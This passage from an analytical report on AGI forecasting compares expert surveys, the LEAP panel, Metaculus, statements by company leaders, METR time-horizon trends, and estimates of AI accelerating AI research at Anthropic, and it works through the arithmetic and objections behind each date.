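Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points, then averages the curves at each year. The headline date, 2047, is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%. It is not the median researcher's answer, although people often describe it that way. It also combines the two kinds of question, which separately would have given dates 17 and 34 years after the survey.

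A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two of a person's three points but usually not all three. One respondent, for example, gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted value was 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that match every point and found that the combined result hardly changed.

The choice of average has a bigger effect. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 6%. The mean is 42% and the median is 30%. In the real survey, a minority of researchers with high probabilities pulls the mean above the median for early dates, and a minority of sceptics pulls it below for later ones. The mean curve therefore rises sooner but takes much longer to get near certainty. Adamczewski calculates that the mean curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843.

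Averaging the years instead would give a useless figure, because a few enormous answers distort the mean. When AI Impacts asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000.

Researchers also disagree more than a single curve shows. Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers and used medians, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But for 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, instead of the median year. He has very low confidence that medians are better than means here, so 2073 is no more the "true" survey result than 2047.

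### Why the same survey gave 2047 and 2116

Machines that can do every task (HLMI) should also be able to do every occupation (FAOL). Yet in each of the first three surveys, the forecast date for FAOL was more than 60 years later than for HLMI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date for FAOL to economics, saying that FAOL requires deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording contradicts this, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that would stay with people even if machines were better at everything. But both questions also included an instruction to ignore work in which being human is an advantage. Some respondents may have overlooked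 these instructions.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two other differences. The HLMI question asked people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", while the FAOL question did not. Fear of war or collapse could explain some of the delay, but it is hard to see how it could explain seven decades. The second difference is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date, the 774 people in the FAOL group had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The 1,714 people in the HLMI group were asked about "every task" without first considering particular occupations. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date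 than someone considering tasks in the abstract.

Other answers fit this explanation. When respondents were given fixed years, the median chance of HLMI was 10% by 2033 and 30% by 2043. 80,000 Hours reports that the median chance of machines being able to do an AI researcher's job was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. Taken literally, the respondents thought machines were more likely to be able to do every job, including AI research, than to be able to do AI research.

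Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected machines to outperform people at every task and then leave the world much as it was for generations. They probably did not. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to defend both dates. The gap between the dates is better evidence that most researchers had no settled view and that their answers were partly a product of the question.

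The surveys are therefore much better at measuring changes in researchers' expectations than at predicting a date. A difference in wording moved the result by 69 years, five times the shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. But the wording was the same in both years, so the shift is good evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner. A planner who needs a date from the 2023 survey should quote the dates for both milestones. Adamczewski found that publications have repeated the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, which makes the researchers look more confident of an early arrival than they were.

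### LEAP's dates and the words "if it happens"

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose numerical test for AGI appeared in the previous section, asks many of the same people new questions every month. The project aims to map what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and why, according to its own report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events.

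In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

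The median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives the overall chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, not 50%.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If it rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057, so the median is seven years later than the headline date. The superforecasters' date of 2047 likewise corresponds to an overall chance of about 40%.

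This calculation is only approximate, because it multiplies two medians that may come from different people. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 30% and 50% respectively. The two medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 86%, 24% and 20%, so the median is 24%. If the second set of answers were 50%, 90% and 30% instead, the two original medians would be the same, but the median chance of AGI by 2050 would be 48%. Multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median avoids this problem, but it requires the individual responses.

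The remaining 20% includes worlds where AGI never arrives, where it arrives after 2100, and where an AI meets the definition but most panelists refuse to say so. The last is a real possibility, given how people argued over GPT-6 Astra. Panelists were forecasting a future vote by the panel as well as the technology, and the definition they would vote on is demanding. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a few occupations in which AI lags could delay AGI for years. The main text of the institute's announcement compares AI with professionals at the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes the milestone as AI outperforming the *top* human at the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A reader who relied on the footnote would think the experts were forecasting something harder.

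Answers to another question in the same wave suggest that many experts expect dramatic change without AGI in this strict sense. Asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, experts gave an average 35% chance that it would be at least comparable to the impact of agriculture, well above the 20% or so for AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may arise because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, but planners concerned with AI's effects should not treat 2057 as the date when those effects begin.

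The wording of an earlier LEAP question caused a public dispute. In November 2025, the institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. A reader objected that the institute had misreported its survey, because the question had asked what share of LEAP's panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality.

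The share of a panel that an expert predicts will choose a scenario is different from a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that AI in 2030 will fall somewhere between the scenarios, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none of them to. Both would answer 23%, although the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report to describe the answers as predicted shares. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of one event, that a majority will agree.

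### Forecasting sites and company leaders

Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, has collected nearly 2,000 forecasts for its main question about AGI. In February 2026 the forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. The estimates then fell steeply for several years, but between early 2025 and early 2026 both dates moved two years later, so forecasters expected a slightly longer wait than they had a year before.

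Metaculus requires an AI to meet four conditions, one of which involves general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so the robotics condition could delay the date. It also considers the definition too loose because an AI might meet all four conditions and still be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea. The Metaculus date is therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to do most office jobs, and could be too early or too late.

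The people running AI companies give the earliest dates. In early 2025 they typically said AGI was two to five years away. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of reaching a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

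Legg's statement is easier to use because it has a probability and a deadline. If 2028 begins without Minimal AGI, Legg will have been wrong to put the chance above even, but not absurdly wrong, since he allowed a 35% chance of that. Hassabis's "two to three years" has no probability attached, so it could be his median or what he thinks will happen if all goes well.

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's (AAAI) 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce AGI. This seems to contradict both men, but it is an opinion about a method and doesn't include a date. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030 because they think somebody will find a better method. It is also unclear what still counts as a current approach, because developers have since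 put much more effort into training by trial and error and into software that lets models work as agents.

| Who | Milestone | When asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,714 researchers | HLMI: machines can do every task | October 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 774 researchers | FAOL: machines can do every occupation | October 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| AAAI survey | AGI by scaling up current approaches | Published 2025 | No date; 76% doubtful |
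| Metaculus | Four conditions, including robotics | February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 50% by about 2057 (2050 if it comes before 2100) |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if so |
| Demis Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
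| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain some of these differences. Legg's 65% and LEAP's 20% by 2039 could both be reasonable if an AI reaches Minimal AGI in 2027 and then takes many years to master the last non-physical occupations. But Hassabis's standard looks at least as demanding as LEAP's, so his disagreement with the median LEAP expert is about how fast AI will improve.

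### Selection and incentives

How people come to be in a survey or panel may affect its forecasts. 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, which may lead them to expect AGI sooner. Comparing groups that used the same definition gives some idea of how large such effects could be. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance that Metaculus's conditions for AGI would be met by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team that had studied AI much more closely, gave a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, so selection cannot explain all of the difference.

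Surveys at specialist meetings have a worse problem, which is that attendance can skew the results. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covered people at a 2026 summit about threats to humanity's survival. One commenter noted that researchers who worry about AI's present harms and doubt that AGI is close would be unlikely to attend. The same discussion also shows how a single date can hide wide uncertainty. In his January 2026 forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting advanced AI soon, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

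AI Impacts has the best defence against the charge of selection bias, because it wrote to everyone it could find at the chosen venues. Critics have still objected that 85% of them did not reply. *FAQ*, Grace's response to such criticisms, cites an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a response rate of around 10% for a mailing list this long. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily opt in or out based on their views of AI's dangers.

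A survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample, so it matters who didn't respond. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who studied in North America. If everyone in that group had responded, the HLMI date would have been slightly earlier. Grace's strongest check for bias is that people who had barely thought about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median chance of human extinction, 5%, as everyone else. This is reassuring about the extinction figure, but it doesn't test the dates for bias.

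Another weakness is that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. Grace and colleagues accept this and say the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. Grace argues that governments have to guess anyway, because deciding whether to regulate a technology depends on a view of what it will do, and that thousands of informed guesses are often better than one official's unstated guess. This is a good reason to consult the surveys, but it does not justify a plan that works only if the median date is right.

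Company leaders have the most obvious incentive to exaggerate, since the belief that AGI is near attracts investors and staff, but they have also seen models that nobody outside their companies has used. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions of AI progress over the last 18 months and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups expected too little. So a planner should allow for optimism in the leaders' dates but not dismiss them. Adding a year or two to Hassabis's estimate gives roughly 2030, still far earlier than LEAP's median.

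### Answers from before the autumn of 2026

Every survey and panel in the table closed before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The LEAP experts answered about four months earlier, and the 2023 AI Impacts respondents had seen nothing newer than GPT-4. Only Hassabis and Legg spoke after the autumn's advances, so part of the gap between their forecasts and the panels' may be due to timing.

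Some experts have changed their minds. On November 19, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027, because AI is speeding up research. But experts who change their minds are more newsworthy than those who don't, so such reports are weak evidence of what the typical expert thinks.

LEAP gives a better idea of how quickly a panel's forecasts change. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Nearly three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.4, even though AI improved a great deal in those nine months. If LEAP repeated its AGI question now, the median would probably be earlier than 2057, but a fall to 2030 would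 be surprising.

An old forecast also implies different probabilities as time passes. The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI and no other evidence has appeared, the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls to about 44%, which is the 40 points assigned to 2028–2047 divided by the 90 points that remain. But people have learned a great deal since 2023, and most of it points towards earlier dates. The survey cannot be used to estimate how much earlier, because its respondents answered before that evidence appeared.

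## Forecasting arrival from measured trends in AI progress

Forecasters can also start from measurements of AI instead of people's opinions. They do this in four steps:

1. Choose an indicator, which is a quantity that rises as AI improves.
2. Estimate how fast the indicator has been growing.
3. Decide what level of the indicator stands for the milestone.
4. Allow for changes in the growth rate, especially if AI speeds up its own development.

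Forecasters can measure the past growth rate, but the level required for AGI and the future growth rate are largely matters of judgement, so two forecasters with the same measurements can predict arrival dates many years apart.

### The time horizon

The best-known indicator is the time horizon measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mainly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives AI models the same tasks. Models almost always succeed at the short ones and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A three-hour horizon means the model completes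 about half of the tasks that take an expert three hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists the horizons of several OpenAI models. GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 45-fold in 29 months, doubling about every 5.3 months. From o1 to GPT-5, it doubled about every 3.7 months. The estimated doubling time therefore depends heavily on the starting point, even when nobody disputes the measurements.

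METR had estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, growing a little over threefold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the new figures, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been moving computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and spending on it could not keep growing as fast once it became a large share of the total.

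The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had finished, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis also could not rule out that harder tasks went to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and distort the growth rate.

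Long horizons are also hard to measure because someone has to find people willing to spend weeks on a test task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's review of public models from November, warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### From a doubling time to a date

The wait until a milestone is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required level to the current one. For example, the milestone might be an AI that completes half of the software projects that take an expert one working month, or 167 hours. GPT-5's horizon was three hours, so the horizon has to grow 56-fold, which is 5.8 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the milestone would arrive 41 months after August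 2025, in December 2028. If each takes 3.6 months, it would arrive after 21 months, in May 2027.

| Required horizon | Doublings from GPT-5 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | December 2028 | May 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | January 2031 | May 2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | January 2033 | May 2029 |

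Raising the required level tenfold, from one working year to ten, delays the forecast date by one or two years, while halving the growth rate doubles the wait. A rough estimate of the required level is therefore good enough, and even a 2.3-fold error in GPT-5's horizon moves these dates by only four to eight months.

The required level also includes a success rate. If a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, requiring 80% instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, or eight to 16 months, to the forecast. Even 80% would be too low for most employers unless someone checked the work.

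All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from seven months, the horizon reaches a working year in April 2029 instead of January 2031. It would also pass every level, however high, within 70 months. Forecasters call such growth superexponential. One plausible reason to expect it is that an AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for a one-year project may not need much more skill for a two-year project. But the data so far cannot show whether this will happen.

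### The AI Futures Model and its anchors

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, builds these steps into a computer simulation called the AI Futures Model. The simulation tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Using ten times as many chips raises effective compute tenfold, and so does using algorithms that need a tenth as many. The forecaster must then specify how much effective compute each milestone requires.

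One early milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally estimated the compute needed for AC from the time horizon alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses" in this approach. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether the trend is superexponential, which can change the forecast date enormously.

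In August 2026 they therefore added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The level of uplift required for AC is much less uncertain, because AC is itself defined in terms of how useful AI is to those companies.

The simplest version needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a required uplift of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

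| Estimate | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32x | September 2028 |

Each alternative in the table has some support. The 32x is the full model's median, the 4x is the average from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, and the 1.2x is the upper end of METR's experimental results. Surveys and experiments have disagreed about the size of the uplift for some time. METR's first experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second experiment became unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those programmers probably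 gain the most from AI, which would make the measured uplift too low.

Self-reports probably err in the other direction. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that people reported a median speed gain of 3x but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. The same month, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. However, if staff always overstate their uplift to the same degree, the estimated doubling time of that uplift can still be about right.

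Revenue is a useful measure of AI progress because customers will not keep paying for a model that is good only at tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to speed up for this to happen. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

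The three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same three people chose the required level for each anchor, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI companies now use AI to do AI research, so better models may lead to still better models sooner. None of the calculations so far accounts for this feedback loop. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes a split between people who expect the loop to lead to fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, and people who see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

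Suppose a milestone requires 36 months of progress at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and it then stays constant, the wait is 18 months. If the pace also rises by 50% after every 12 months' worth of progress, from 2x to 3x to 4.5x, the three stages take 6, 4 and 2.7 months, and the wait falls to less than 13 months. But ideas also get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If each stage takes 50% more work than the one before, every stage lasts six months and the wait is 18 months again. Whether AI progress keeps accelerating or continues at a steady pace depends on which of these effects is stronger.

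Work that AI cannot speed up also limits the loop. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could only make it five times faster. The remaining 20% might include choosing which questions to study or waiting for experiments to finish.

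### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR worked from records and conversations and did not try the unreleased models itself.

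METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models reduced the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'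 are.

The unreleased models also affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos Preview. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 to 1.69 times the old rate fits about as well. A one-off jump would be weak evidence about 2027, so a forecaster who prefers this reading should extrapolate the lower rate.

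METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but they described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

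Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

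*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A reputation for fast progress attracts investors, but the company had been more cautious than METR. In August it said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, while its private report put the figure just below two. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The finding that progress has accelerated is therefore fairly credible. The 80% figure is much less credible because the reasons for it were redacted.

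### From doubled progress to tenfold research labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much from METR's public report. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has four steps:

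1. Capabilities are improving twice as fast, and AI is the main reason.
2. Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. If they used to supply half of the total, they must now improve three times as fast. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
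3. Better algorithms come from research labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by compute. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
4. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers keeps growing at its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is about tenfold.

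A tenfold acceleration means that Anthropic's researchers get as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, calls this serial labour acceleration and considered even a fourfold acceleration very unlikely at the time. Having ten times as many staff would speed up the work less, since large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

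Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally reported a 12-fold speedup, which seems to fit, but the figure comes from emoji-reaction polls. Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026) of METR started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

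A tenfold increase is therefore possible, but the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If the 1.4 figure for all developers is right and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI has made progress 1.32 times as fast. Cotra's second and third steps turn this into a labour increase of only 2.2 to 2.7 times, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. The result also depends on how much weight the formula gives labour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which alone lowers Cotra's range of 4–9 times to 3.5–7.4 times.

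### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029.

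METR found that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and about 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Starting from this figure, the forecasters estimated the date of SAR in several ways. "Research taste" in the table is skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
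| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each extra capability point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |

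The last method was to run the model many times with different assumptions and keep only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026 made the forecast date later, because this ruled out many of the runs with the fastest growth.

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of the methods use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic. If those are wrong, most of the dates are too. Another problem with the filtered model is that, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the August version had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance. The speedup may be an unlikely outcome that the model allows for, or the model may be wrong in a way that filtering cannot fix. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the model's failure and reached no firm conclusion.

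The 35–65% forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays TED-AI beyond 2027, the range falls to 28–52%. That is still far higher than the estimate from the LEAP experts in the previous section, who gave about a 20% chance of reaching an easier milestone than TED-AI by 2039.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. Small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift the forecast dates substantially, and the measurements are noisy.

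### Objections to the inference

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a marking scheme can check. Much of research is less well specified, such as choosing a worthwhile question, noticing that a surprising result is a mistake, and deciding when to give up. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and found that the best ones still struggle with such things, despite excellent benchmark results. SAR requires an AI to do all of them better than the best human researchers, so anyone who forecasts it by extrapolating benchmark scores has to assume that these abilities will improve at a similar rate.

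The step from SAR to TED-AI needs a separate argument. The most detailed published criticism of the forecast, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), points out that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. Sceptics have long argued that an AI that excels at AI research would still need data from law, medicine or engineering to outdo the best people in those fields, and that collecting this data takes time. METR's findings do not weaken that argument. It is a strong objection to the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI but does not affect the forecast for SAR.

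Tadepalli's next objection affects both. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in *experiment* compute. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to let them run more experiments, so Anthropic probably increased experiment compute faster than before. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes algorithms improve 1.37 times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. The labour increase that Cotra's calculation requires would then fall from 3.5–7.4 times to 2–4.2 times.

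In a later article, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that accounting for growth in R&D compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If the share were exactly half, AI would have made progress about 1.45 times as fast instead of 1.7, which would give later dates for SAR. AI arguably deserves credit for the extra experiments too, because it made them worth running, but a forecast depends more on whether the growth in compute can continue. A company can move chips from other uses only until there are none left to move, and then it has to wait for new ones.

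Tadepalli also doubts that the labour uplift is as large as staff say. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company whose AI made researchers seven times as fast would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than give up the AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. This implies that the newer models make them about 1.3 times as fast, far less than seven or twelve times. The comparison is inexact because the question leaves out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave and the answers come from a different company. But people probably find it easier to judge what they would trade for a tool than to express its value as a multiple.

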